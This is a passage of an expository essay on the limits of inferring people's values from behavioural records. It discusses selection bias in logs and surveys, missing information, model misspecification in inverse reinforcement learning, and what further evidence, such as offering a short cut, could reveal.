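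Researchers can weaken the assumption about what people share. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) assumes that everyone sees the same features in an item, but lets each person's score depend on those features in any way. It sets each person's average score to zero, because comparisons show only differences between scores. This doesn't affect anyone's ranking of the items, but the scores then can't show whether one person cares more about the whole set than another does.

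None of this separates a student's enjoyment of reading a textbook from what they expect to gain from it later. Methods that pool data on people's plans must also assume something about those plans. Yao and colleagues, for example, let people differ in patience but assumed they all had the same reward function. An observer could more plausibly assume that students share an environment, such as how much an evening of study improves their chances, and use everyone's records to learn about it. The observer would still have to infer each student's goals separately.

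Pooling can also hide unusual goals when each person is observed only briefly. Suppose 99% of people work on 12% of evenings, and the other 1% have a goal that makes them work on 88%. If the observer sees someone work on one evening, the probability that she has the unusual goal is 7%. It rises to 36% after two evenings of work and 80% after three. An observer who saw every person in the population for just one evening would therefore guess that each person with the unusual goal didn't have it.

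## Records that contain only online behaviour

Google and Facebook hold long records on individuals, but these records cover only what people do online. An observer could trace someone's clicks for a decade and still miss the offline events that explain them.

### A term of reading without the exam

Steinhardt and Evans gave the example of a student who goes online most days to read course notes and Wikipedia for a class. She then sits the final exam, passes the class and gets an internship because she did well. A log would probably include the reading, but it is much less likely to include these later events. They accepted that an observer could infer some of the events from other sources, such as emails, but still expected the events to be under-represented compared with the visits to Wikipedia.

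If she reads on 100 evenings, a log missing only the exam and the internship still contains 100 of the 102 events. But the observer can't tell from it whether she is like Clara, who enjoys her work, or like Daniel, who works for a later benefit.

The log is long enough to provide a clue, because it includes the evenings after the exam, when someone like Daniel would read 27% of the time instead of 88%. The observer would see the drop but not the reason for it. The student may have taken the exam, abandoned the course or switched to a printed textbook. If she took the exam, the reading was probably a means to an end, but if she switched to a textbook, she is studying as much as before and the log no longer records it.

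Online records can lack people, actions, information or outcomes, and each kind of gap causes a different error. When people are missing, the observer learns only about those who are left. Steinhardt and Evans pointed out that many people have limited ability to use a computer, so an observer can't learn what they value from computer logs.

Missing offline actions also distort the apparent preferences of people who are in the log. Suppose the student studies on 88% of evenings but uses a printed textbook on half of those. The log shows her studying on only 44% of evenings. An observer who assumes that she rested on the others will calculate log-odds of −0.24 instead of 2 and conclude that she slightly prefers resting.

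Sensible choices look like mistakes when the record lacks the information behind them, such as a measurement that a doctor used to choose a treatment but nobody wrote down. If the record also leaves out the outcome someone is working towards, the steps of their plan look like the goal. For example, reading looks like the student's goal when the log doesn't include the exam.

### Why a bigger record doesn't fill the gaps

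Some gaps in a record are harmless. If a faulty logger drops a random third of someone's choices, the rest will have the same mix of study and leisure on average, and a longer log will give a more precise estimate of that mix. Selective missingness is harmful because the chance that a choice is recorded depends on what the observer wants to estimate. If a platform records most of the student's leisure and little of her study, its log will exaggerate her taste for leisure, however long it runs. As *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) recounts, the statistician Donald Rubin described this problem in 1976 using the probability that a value is recorded given all the values, including the missing ones.

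An observer who knows nothing about the missing choices can still work out how wrong the record could be. Suppose a log contains 30% of a person's choices, and 80% of the recorded choices are for leisure. If u is the share of leisure among the unrecorded choices, then

true share of leisure = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × u = 0.24 + 0.7u

Since u could be anything from 0 to 1, the true share lies anywhere from 24% to 94%. The economist Charles Manski introduced bounds of this kind in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989). The range is 70 percentage points wide because 70% of the choices are missing. A billion more recorded choices would make the 80% figure much more precise but wouldn't narrow the range. If every choice were between the same two options, softmax choice with β = 1 would put the value of leisure between 1.2 below and 2.8 above that of the alternative, so the observer couldn't tell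 which option the person preferred.

In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) applied the same reasoning to an American election poll. The pollsters had tried to reach more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 answered. Of those who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of 2.5 points. Without any assumption about the voters who didn't answer, the estimate becomes 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points. Contacting more voters would not reduce the 49.3 points if the response rate stayed the same.

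Assumptions about the missing voters reduce the margin. If between 30% and 70% of them preferred Trump, it falls to 19.7 points. If their support for him was no higher than the respondents' and at most 10 points lower, the margin is 5.1 points and the estimate is 49.5%. In the leisure example, assuming that leisure makes up between 30% and 70% of the unrecorded choices would narrow the range to 45% to 73%. The observer would need some reason to believe this, and would also need to know that the log contains 30% of the choices. A platform can't calculate that share from its own records, because it can't count the choices people make elsewhere.

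Manski's bounds describe the worst case. For the actual error, Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula:

recorded average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

In this formula, f is the fraction of the population in the record, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between the quantity and whether it enters the record. The formula holds however the record was made, because it only rearranges the definition of the error. In a random sample, ρ is zero on average and tends to be tiny when the population is large, but it can be larger when people or companies decide what to record.

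Meng estimated from a large survey that ρ was about −0.005 for voting for Trump in 2016, because his supporters were slightly less likely to report their preference. At that value, replies from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would understate his support by about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people would typically be about as far off. The usual formula would give the 2.3 million replies a margin of error below 0.1 points, so a pollster who relied on it would be very confident in the wrong figure. If the correlation is 0.05, a record covering half the population is no more accurate than a random sample of 400 people.

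Meng's formula gives a much worse result for the leisure example. If the true share of leisure is 50%, the log is off by 30 percentage points and ρ is about 0.39. The log is then about as accurate as three choices picked at random, however many choices it contains. The conventional effective sample size would not reflect this error. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that this measure accounts for the extra variance from giving people unequal weights but not for selection bias.

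An observer can't estimate ρ from the record alone, because the record doesn't show what was left out. An earlier case with a known answer can sometimes help. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found a similar bias against Trump voters in a survey of 60,000 people before and after the 2024 election. The survey had 4,222 respondents in Texas and 88 in Wyoming, but these samples predicted Trump's vote share only as accurately as random samples of 19 and 17 people would have. Correcting each state's estimate with the average correlation from 2016 cut the typical error from 13 points to 5.

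The correction worked because the 2016 votes had been counted and the bias had changed little since then. No comparable count exists for what people value, so there is nothing to calibrate a behavioural log against.

### People who aren't in the record

Health authorities counted COVID-19 vaccine doses, which gave researchers a rare chance to check large online data sets against the truth. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the official American count with three online surveys. One recruited about 250,000 respondents a week through Facebook. The Census Bureau ran another, contacting people by email and text message and getting about 75,000 responses per round. By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau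 survey by 14. The third survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 respondents per round and was 4 points too high. The Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses estimated April vaccination less accurately than a random sample of 10 people would have.

Education explains part of the error. People without a college degree were less likely to report being vaccinated, and the Facebook survey under-represented them by nearly 20 points, even after weighting. But the Census Bureau adjusted its results for education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Adjusting for a characteristic only helps if, within each group, the people who respond resemble those who don't. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political partisanship and living in a rural area may have contributed to the remaining error.

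Axios and Ipsos recruited their panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to members who had no internet at home. In one round, leaving out the 21 respondents from this group raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a point, further from the truth. The group is too small to explain most of the difference between the surveys, but the change shows the direction of the error from leaving out people who are offline. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted the same round using only age and gender, two of the characteristics Facebook's survey had used, the estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Facebook's, so careful recruitment mattered at least as much as weighting.

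Large errors also occurred outside Facebook and the United States. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a benchmark vaccination rate and found a median error of 9.8 points. Twenty-four of the surveys significantly overestimated the rate, and five significantly underestimated it.

A behavioural log avoids one source of these errors because it includes users who would never answer a survey. It still excludes people who don't use the service, and their number varies greatly between countries. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) reports that 87% of American adults were active on Facebook in 2021, compared with 40% of Indian adults, and that 76% of those Indian users were men. The Indian version of the Facebook survey had about 25,000 responses a week, but it overestimated vaccination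 by 37 points on average and was typically only as accurate as a random sample of two people. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people overestimated it by 14 points on average and was typically as accurate as a random sample of nine.

Yang and colleagues also found that the Facebook data were more useful for estimating differences than levels. In both countries, the effective sample size was larger for changes in vaccination over time than for the vaccination rate itself. In the United States, it was also larger for the difference between women and men. If a survey is always 15 points too high, subtracting one week's estimate from the next removes the error. But the error in the American surveys grew over time, and Bradley and colleagues found that the two large surveys overestimated how fast vaccination was rising.

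This matters for inferring values because the methods that separate enjoyment of an activity from its later benefits also rely on differences, such as how much more someone works when the work leads to something. A log could miss some of the work and still show this difference, as long as it missed the same amount in each case. But over a long plan, the amount it misses may change. For example, if a student moves from her laptop to the library as an exam approaches, the log will show her studying less at the time she is studying most.

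### Actions on other devices

Even records of online behaviour are often incomplete. Researchers who study media use sometimes recruit volunteers to install tracking software. In *Uncovering digital trace data biases*, Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues (2025) examined commercial panels of this kind in Spain, Portugal and Italy. More than 70% of participants used at least one device or browser that the software didn't track. In simulations, these gaps often substantially biased estimates of how much online media people consumed. The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, where Bosch Jover works, notes that the simulations might not capture all the complexities of real behaviour.

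The number and type of devices people used explained the gaps better than their personal characteristics, so weighting the panel by age or gender would probably not remove the bias. It would be better to ask people which devices they use, or to encourage them to install the software on every device, as the Leverhulme Centre suggests.

In an earlier doctoral thesis, Bosch (2023) found that web-tracking measures of media exposure had low validity but remarkably high reliability. They gave consistent results but did not measure exposure very well, like bathroom scales that always read five kilograms too low. An observer who checked a log by collecting more of it would get the same answer again and might mistake this for confirmation. Cernat, Keusch and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Measurement Quality in Digital Trace Data and Surveys*, likewise caution that tracking data on smartphone use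 may not always be better than asking people.

According to *Improving the Quality of Individual-Level Web Tracking* (2024), existing methods for tracking desktop computers also neglect the content of pages and the many sites that people rarely visit. These rarely visited sites may be the most informative about long-term plans. A student might open her course notes a hundred times but the page for internship applications only once.

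A company whose users log in can recognise them on every device, so its records have fewer gaps of this kind. But those records cover only what users do on the company's own services and on sites that share data with it. If a student studies on her university's website and relaxes on a video platform, the platform's log will not include her studying.

### Information the observer never had

Missing information is sometimes easier to detect, because it can make recorded choices look inconsistent. Benac and colleagues, who developed the method for estimating how much a record could be missing, give an example. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the record leaves out blood pressure, it shows doctors choosing B 75% of the time for patients who look alike. Ordinary IRL might infer that B is better and that a quarter of the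 decisions were mistakes. With softmax choice and β = 1, it would estimate B's value as 1.1 higher than A's for every patient, and a machine that acted on this estimate would give B to patients who need A.

Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are nearly always right. Their method first uses ordinary IRL to fit one reward function to all the trajectories. It then holds this reward function fixed and allows each trajectory its own bonuses and penalties for particular actions in particular situations. For example, a patient with low blood pressure might get a bonus for treatment A. The method searches for the smallest adjustments that make the recorded actions close to optimal, and uses their total size to measure how much could be missing.

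In simulated navigation tasks, the experts turned left or right depending on facts hidden from the observer. In the simplest task, ordinary IRL matched 68% of the actions at the turning point, while the adjusted version matched nearly all of them. The average size of the adjustments was 1.2 when one hidden fact controlled one turn, 1.1 when one fact controlled two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts controlled two turns. The average size therefore followed the amount of hidden information more closely than the number of decisions it affected.

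The other tests used a simulator of brain tumour treatment and real data on the treatment of low blood pressure in 1,684 intensive-care admissions. Benac and colleagues hid different parts of each record from the algorithm:

| Data | What the algorithm could see | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched after adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour simulator | Everything except one tissue measurement | 94% | 98% | 0.54 |
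| Tumour simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 92% | 97% | 0.91 |
| Tumour simulator | Time only | 88% | 96% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63% | 89% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and variables that predict little | 55% | 91% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.66 |

The adjustments grew as the experimenters hid more useful information. Adding variables that predicted little made almost no difference. The size of the adjustments is more informative than the improvement in matching, because the method fits each trajectory's adjustments to the same actions it then tries to match, and large enough adjustments could reproduce any sequence of actions.

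The adjustments were still substantial when the algorithm was given the full intensive-care record. Doctors may have used information that the record lacks, such as what they noticed at the bedside. But they may also have had different habits or made mistakes, and the method would attribute these to missing information too, because it assumes near-perfect decisions.

The method would probably not detect that the student's exam is missing from the log. Ordinary IRL can't explain why doctors give different treatments to patients who look identical, so in that case the method has something to adjust. But a reward for reading fully explains why a student reads her notes nearly every evening, so the smallest adjustment is none. A log can therefore omit the whole purpose of her behaviour and still look complete by this measure.

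### Engagement and later satisfaction

Recommender systems, which choose the next post or video someone sees, commonly learn from engagement, such as clicks and time spent watching. The logs contain plenty of these actions, but they usually don't record whether the person was later glad to have spent the time, which is the outcome that matters for inferring their values.

Engagement depends on what a user expects when she chooses. Suppose she expects another video to be worth 2 more to her than going to bed, so she watches it 88% of the time. If she loses 3 by being tired the next day, but never considers this in the evening, her log will look just like that of a user who sleeps well.

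Return visits are a natural check, because someone who regrets using a service might stop, and the log already records them. But Bob, the smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's example, returns to cigarettes every day, and that may be because of his addiction. People can also stop using a service because it worked. Someone who has just found a flat has little reason to return to a site that lists flats, though she may be one of its most satisfied users.

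A platform could ask people how they feel about the time they spent, but it can ask only those who still use it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who try an app, 600 come to regret it. If half of those 600 leave within a month and everyone else stays, 300 of the remaining 700 regret using it. Even if every remaining user answered a survey truthfully, the survey would show a regret rate of 43% instead of 60%. If only 2% of them answered, Manski's bounds on the regret rate among remaining users would be 98 percentage points wide without further assumptions.

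### What purchases, messages and locations can add

A defender of online records could reply that they contain much more than clicks. People buy textbooks, email their employers and carry phones that record their location, so a company that combined these sources might be able to reconstruct the exam and the internship. The reach of online tracking supports this. *Exposed* (Shen and Sood, 2025) combined browsing data from a large representative sample of Americans with information on how websites track visitors. More than 99% of them encountered at least one advertising tracker or third-party cookie. Within 48 hours, over half had visited a site that used a more invasive technique, such as recording visitors' keystrokes.

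Searches and visits can also reveal events that happen offline. Claassen and Revilla (2026) describe apps that record the websites participants visit, the terms they search for and the other apps they use. Visits to pages about foetal development, for example, can point to a pregnancy. Similar records could reveal an exam. If a confirmation email gives the date and the student's phone is in the exam hall that morning, the observer can work out how many evenings she had left before the exam each time she chose to study. That would restore a crucial part of her state and explain why she stopped reading.

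Outcomes can also be recorded selectively, since people may be more likely to announce a pass than a failure. Suppose 70% of students who study pass, compared with 20% of those who don't, and a pass leaves a trace 80% of the time but a failure only 20% of the time. Among students whose results are visible, 90% of those who studied and 50% of those who didn't will have passed. Studying then appears to raise the chance of passing by 40 percentage points rather than the true 50.

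An observer who used the wrong figure would also misjudge the value of a pass. Suppose students' choices show that they expect studying to bring a later benefit worth 3 to them. If the true figure is 50 points, a pass is worth 6, but the observer would infer about 7.4. That error might be tolerable, and the observer could avoid it by using results that the university sends to everyone, whether they passed or not.

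An outcome doesn't show what the goal was. The student may have studied only to avoid failing and been surprised by the offer of an internship. Another student may have studied for years to get the same internship and been turned down. An observer who assumes that people wanted whatever happened would take the internship for the first student's goal and miss that it was the second's. Applications, saved job advertisements and messages about a student's hopes would be better evidence, because she produces them before the outcome is known.

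Adding purchases and locations to a log of online behaviour would fill in some plans much more than others. Someone saving for a house is likely to leave payments, searches and official documents at every stage, even if she never buys one. Someone who spends years looking after a parent, or keeping up a friendship in person, may leave very few such records. An observer who treated the enlarged log as complete could therefore conclude that people care mostly about things that involve paying or filling in a form.

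## Why the wrong explanation can predict better

A company that combined someone's purchases, messages and locations might record a whole plan, from the first evening of work to the result. Steinhardt and Evans's second point is that even this record may not be enough to identify the person's goal, because an explanation that leaves out the goal can predict the recorded actions better than one that includes it.

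### Ninety-nine dull days

Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. Suppose the goal is to pass an exam, which she sits on day 100. A model in which she enjoys dull work predicts that she will work every day, and it is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the exam could be right every day, but if it wrongly predicts a day of rest twice, its accuracy drops to 98%, below that of the enjoyment model.

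The log-score is a finer measure. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to what actually happened, so a perfect score is 0 and worse scores are more negative. It is also the measure that matters in Bayesian IRL, where the likelihood is the product of the same probabilities. If the enjoyment model gives work a probability of 99% every day, its score is

99 × log 0.99 + log 0.01 = −1.0 − 4.6 = −5.6

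Most of the other model's loss comes from day 100. If the goal model gives 90% to the right action that day, it loses only 0.1 there. It can then lose up to 5.5 over the other 99 days before it falls behind, which means giving work about 94.6% on each of them. At 94%, its total score is −6.2, which is worse than the other model's.

A model can easily fall below 94.6% because of mistakes unrelated to what the person values. Suppose the goal model gives work a 99% probability on most days but only 50% on Sundays, when she works on Sundays too. With 14 Sundays in the record, it scores −10.7 and loses badly, even though it has the right goal and exam date.

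The goal model has less room for error when the plan is longer. Suppose the enjoyment model always gives work a probability equal to how often it occurs. To predict as well, the goal model has to give work a probability of at least 70% on ordinary days of a ten-day plan, 94.6% for a hundred-day plan and 98.2% for a year-long plan.

Short windows can shrink the margin further. A hundred-day plan contains 91 different ten-day windows, and only one of them includes day 100, while most days appear in ten. If the record contains each window once, day 100 makes up 1 of 910 recorded days instead of 1 of 100. An enjoyment model fitted to this record would give work a probability of 99.9%, and the goal model would need to give it at least 99.2% on ordinary days to predict better.

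### What more data does to a wrong model

Log-scores add up across people, so a small advantage for the wrong explanation grows with the size of the data set. Suppose an observer starts with even odds between the enjoyment model and the goal model that gives work a 94% probability. Each person's hundred days of behaviour multiply the odds in favour of enjoyment by about 1.9. After ten people the odds are about 550 to one, and after a hundred people they are more than 10²⁷ to one.

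If the goal model assigned work a probability of 95.5% instead of 94%, the odds in its favour would grow by a factor of about 2.6 with each person observed. A 1.5-percentage-point difference on ordinary days therefore determines which explanation the observer becomes almost certain of.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a general version of this. Even if none of the observer's candidate models is right, the posterior concentrates near the ones with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true process. This divergence is the average log-score lost by using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. With enough data, the observer therefore settles on the candidate that best predicts the kind of behaviour in the record, even if it is wrong about the goal.

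The result holds only under certain technical conditions. The review *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) describes simulations in which the posterior did not settle on the single closest model, because a blend of several models was closer to the truth than any one of them. The blend would not help an observer who wants to know the goal, since it too is favoured for how well it predicts the data.

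The observer's stated uncertainty also becomes unreliable. When the model is right and there is plenty of data, the observer's 95% range will contain the true value about 95% of the time. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) warns that with a misspecified model, the actual rate could be arbitrarily far from 95%. The range can be too wide or too narrow, according to *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023). With a billion short windows, the greater danger is that the range is too narrow, because it shrinks as data accumulate while the distance between the closest model and the truth stays the same.

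More data of the same kind would reduce overfitting, but it would not fix this error. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* illustrates the difference by fitting a straight line to the curve y = x². If the data lie evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1, and if they lie between 2 and 3, it has a slope of 5. More points from the same range give a more precise estimate of the same slope, but the line still fits poorly elsewhere on the curve. Similarly, a record of ordinary working days covers only part of a plan, and the reward function that fits those days best may fit the last day very badly.

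Steinhardt also cautions against trusting a quantity because of its name. Economists often infer a "utility function" from purchases, but it need not match what people care about. Suppose people prefer cold drinks on warm days and the record leaves out the temperature. As with the doctors whose records lacked blood pressure, the model might treat sensible choices as noise, or it might attribute the preference to something that varies with temperature, such as the price of ice cream. Either mistake can improve the fit while making the inferred values worse.

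### Whether the details give the goal away

Steinhardt and Evans considered the objection that if a student is preparing for an exam, a model that includes the exam should predict the details of her work better. She practises past papers and skips chapters that are not on the syllabus, while someone who enjoys the subject reads whatever looks interesting.

The arithmetic supports the objection, because a tiny advantage in predicting details is enough if it recurs every day. The goal model that gives work a 94% probability trails the enjoyment model by only 0.63 over the hundred days. Suppose the record also shows which of ten chapters she reads each day, and the enjoyment model gives each chapter a 10% probability. If the goal model gave the right chapter 10.1%, it would gain about 1.0 over the 99 working days and overtake the enjoyment model.

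But a model can also learn the details without the goal, such as the rule that chapter 4 usually follows chapter 3, or that people do more exercises in the third month than in the first. Such a model might predict her reading very well without representing the exam. The objection succeeds only if including the goal improves predictions beyond what habits and sequences provide.

Steinhardt and Evans doubted that correctly inferring plans would make a model the better predictor, by analogy with language modelling. Linguists describe sentences as trees, in which phrases sit inside larger phrases. In "the books that the student left on the table were heavy", the verb agrees with "books", eight words earlier. An n-gram model ignores the tree and predicts each word from the few words before it, so it might well predict "was" after "table". Researchers nevertheless found that n-gram models and similarly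 simple sequence models predicted text better than models built on trees, or at least they kept using the simple ones. Steinhardt and Evans suggested that trees helped mainly in uncommon sentences with long-range or nested dependencies, which contributed little to the average score. Correctly inferring plans might likewise improve the average score too little to make a model the better predictor.

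Large language models have since changed what this comparison suggests. They too learn by predicting the next piece of text, without a built-in grammar. The 2017 reply has held up in that general sequence models did beat models designed around linguistic theory. But they did so by learning long-range structure. They can make a verb agree with a distant subject, close a bracket opened hundreds of lines earlier in a program and keep track of an argument over many pages. Learning rare dependencies does improve prediction when a model is flexible enough and there is enough text for the rare cases to add up. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also cites experiments in which language models combined scattered pieces of information from their training data and used the result in other tasks.

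The analogy with language is therefore a much weaker reason for pessimism than it was in 2017. However, a program or a novel is a long record that contains both ends of each dependency. If language models had trained only on ten-word fragments, they could not have learned which bracket closes another a hundred lines earlier, however many fragments they saw. Most behavioural records are more like these fragments than like whole programs or novels.

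### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Even with long records, accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has found the mechanism behind the data. Vafa and colleagues tested this with planetary motion, where the mechanism is known. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in large language models, to predict the next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

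Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further, on some examples of the gravitational force on a planet, to predict the force elsewhere. A few examples should have been enough if it had learned something like Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. When they searched for the formula that best described those predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five did not involve the planet's distance from the sun. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

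For an observer of people, the positions correspond to actions and the force to the reward function behind them. A second experiment, on the board game Othello, comes closer to showing what such a model learns instead. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on records of moves, and the networks' top predictions were legal at least about 90% of the time. But when they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong in a way that left the same moves available, so it had recovered enough of the board to predict which moves were legal. Similarly, a model of a student could learn enough about her to predict what she will do tomorrow evening without learning what she is studying for.

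In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with planets to design choices. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no initial indication that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. It learned only a rough map of space, on which a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. Liu and colleagues gave their networks positions as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

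When the network could use 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly and the force on the planet less well. When it could use only the last two, the reverse was true. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian, after the astronomer who described the orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network made better predictions because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. A researcher who chose the network with the better predictions would therefore have rejected the one that came closer to the mechanism.

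This does not make the ellipse a bad description of the orbits in the data. The ellipse and a model based on forces would give different predictions if, for example, a passing star pulled a planet off course. Liu and colleagues expect only the force-based model to predict such a case correctly, but they did not test it. Their method shows what information a network contains, but Vafa and colleagues point out that a network may contain information it does not use.

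The short context helped here because two successive positions give a planet's position and velocity, which are enough to work out where it goes next. But observing a student on two successive evenings does not normally reveal her plan.

### How much a small modelling error matters

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters a lot whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a discouraging answer and an encouraging one.

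Hong and colleagues prove a discouraging result for continuous actions, such as how far to press a pedal. For any data set and any assumed model, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead the observer to infer a reward far from the true one. This holds even if every recorded action is the person's most likely choice. The proof gives the person a slight extra tendency towards the exact pedal positions in the data. Any exact position is so improbable that this hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but it can completely change the inferred reward. They consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

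Their encouraging answer is an upper limit on the average error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between true and assumed behaviour

The divergence is again Kullback–Leibler, averaged over the states the person visits. The number c measures how sharply each action's probability responds to changes in the reward. The limit holds only if c is greater than zero, which roughly means that as something becomes more valuable, a person can never become first less likely and then more likely to take an action. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but also many natural biases that satisfy it.

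Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in three small grid worlds. A simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a longer route past lava to a goal worth more, and the observer had to infer how much more. Some simulated people underestimated their chance of slipping, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. They also used Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position by watching pilots who misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to fly.

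For the last test, Hong and colleagues recorded ten human players, who often crashed before moving far enough sideways because they did not allow properly for gravity. The observer's model started as a nearly perfect pilot, and the error in the inferred position fell as the experimenters gradually mixed in a policy trained to imitate the players. Across all the tests, they saw no sign of a small modelling error causing a disastrous error in the reward.

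These results are encouraging when the data could identify the reward if the model were right. Hong and colleagues assumed this, and each of their experiments had a single unknown number. But short records of long plans may not separate Daniel's dislike of work from its later benefit, in which case c is zero and the limit disappears. Planning far ahead also weakens the guarantee. When the person misjudges how actions change the state, the paper's limit on the divergence grows with 1/(1 − γ)², so it is 2,500 times looser at a discount factor γ of 0.99 than at 0.5.

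Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measured errors differently. Hong and colleagues compared the numbers that define two reward functions. But reward functions with similar numbers can rank all policies in opposite orders, and ones with very different numbers can rank them the same. Skalse and Abate first remove differences that do not affect the ranking, such as overall scale. Their distance is then 0 for identical rankings, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.5 for unrelated ones.

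By this measure, they prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee a good answer if the observed policy changes even slightly. Softmax choice is continuous because small changes in the reward produce small changes in behaviour. Suppose one student values an evening of study 0.02 more than rest and another values it 0.02 less. Under softmax, they study on 50.5% and 49.5% of evenings respectively, so a one-percentage-point error in the observed frequency would reverse the inferred preference. Ruling out such weak preferences does not restore the guarantee, because two reward functions can contain large values that have no effect on behaviour and still differ only slightly in the part that does.

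Skalse and Abate also prove that a slight error about how the environment works, or in the discount factor, can be enough to make the inferred rewards very wrong. Suppose an evening of study teaches the student a chapter with probability 0.8, and she gets a reward of 100 when it does and −400 when it doesn't. These cancel on average, so she behaves as if neither existed. If the probability were 0.79, they would average −5, which would put her off studying. An observer who mistakenly used 0.79 could therefore draw a very wrong conclusion about her rewards from behaviour that fits the model perfectly.

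Few people have preferences like these, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analyse the worst case, where one pair of awkward reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. An observer could restore the guarantee by ruling out such rewards as implausible, provided that the true reward isn't excluded by mistake. In their longer paper, they also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that misspecified models can cause large errors in the inferred reward but better models reduce them.

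The experiments give reasonable grounds for optimism about tasks like landing a spacecraft, where the record runs to the end of the task and there are few unknowns. There is more reason for pessimism about long plans, even when the rewards are ordinary, because a short record can be too little to tell apart ordinary people like Clara and Daniel.

### Weighting the predictions that matter

If ordinary days outweigh the day that reveals the goal, an obvious remedy is to give that day more weight. Steinhardt and Evans suggested identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward function and concentrating on getting those right.

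This works well in the 99-day example. Suppose the goal model gives work a probability of only 90% on ordinary days. With equal weights, it would easily lose to the enjoyment model. If day 100 counts three times, the goal model wins with a score of −10.7 against −13.5, even after the enjoyment model's daily probability is adjusted to suit the new weights.

Choosing the day is difficult because an observer who knows that day 100 is the exam already knows most of what the method is supposed to discover. Without that knowledge, the exam is just another unusual day, like one when she was ill or visited a friend. Giving extra weight to all unusual days would also make the model better at explaining what she does when ill.

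The observer could instead list several candidate reward functions and give more weight to situations in which they predict different actions. The observer doesn't need to know which candidate is right, but the list has to include the true goal and the record has to include those situations. Day 100 is missing from 90 of the 91 ten-day windows, and in the one that includes it, extra weight makes the conclusion depend heavily on a single choice.

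Steinhardt proposed a broader standard that requires a model to predict well in many situations that could arise as well as in those that did. The enjoyment model would fail because it would predict the wrong action if someone cancelled the exam or moved it forward. But he conceded that it is unclear how to train a model to do this, since the record does not contain what people would have done in situations that never occurred.

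### When a short cut appears

The enjoyment model's mistake leads to bad predictions when circumstances change. Suppose that on the morning of day 50, the university offers to pass the student based on her coursework. The goal model predicts that she will accept and stop working, while the enjoyment model still assigns a 99% probability to her working the next day. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a model like this fails even for someone who only wants to predict behaviour.

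A machine that used the model to help her would act against her interests as well as mispredict her behaviour. Under softmax choice with β = 1, working on 99% of days implies that she values a day of work 4.6 more than a day of rest. If the machine assumed that accepting the offer would replace her remaining 50 days of work with rest, it would calculate a loss of 230 and turn the offer down on her behalf. The version fitted to ten-day windows, which assigns work a probability of 99.9%, would put the loss at about 340.

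## What further evidence can recover

The offer to pass the student on her coursework exposes the wrong model because it separates the work from its result. An observer could use people's responses to such offers to find the right model in the first place. Longer records, direct questions and general knowledge of human plans can also supply some of what short records lack, but they all rely on assumptions, and some are expensive or intrusive.

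### Offering a short cut

Take Clara, who likes an evening of work by 2 and doesn't care about its result, and Daniel, who dislikes the work by 1 but values the result at 3. On a single evening when they can only work or rest, their choices look the same. Now someone offers them a short cut, which brings the same result and takes no more effort than resting. Under softmax choice with β = 1, they respond very differently:

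| | Work | Rest | Short cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Clara | 2 | 0 | 0 |
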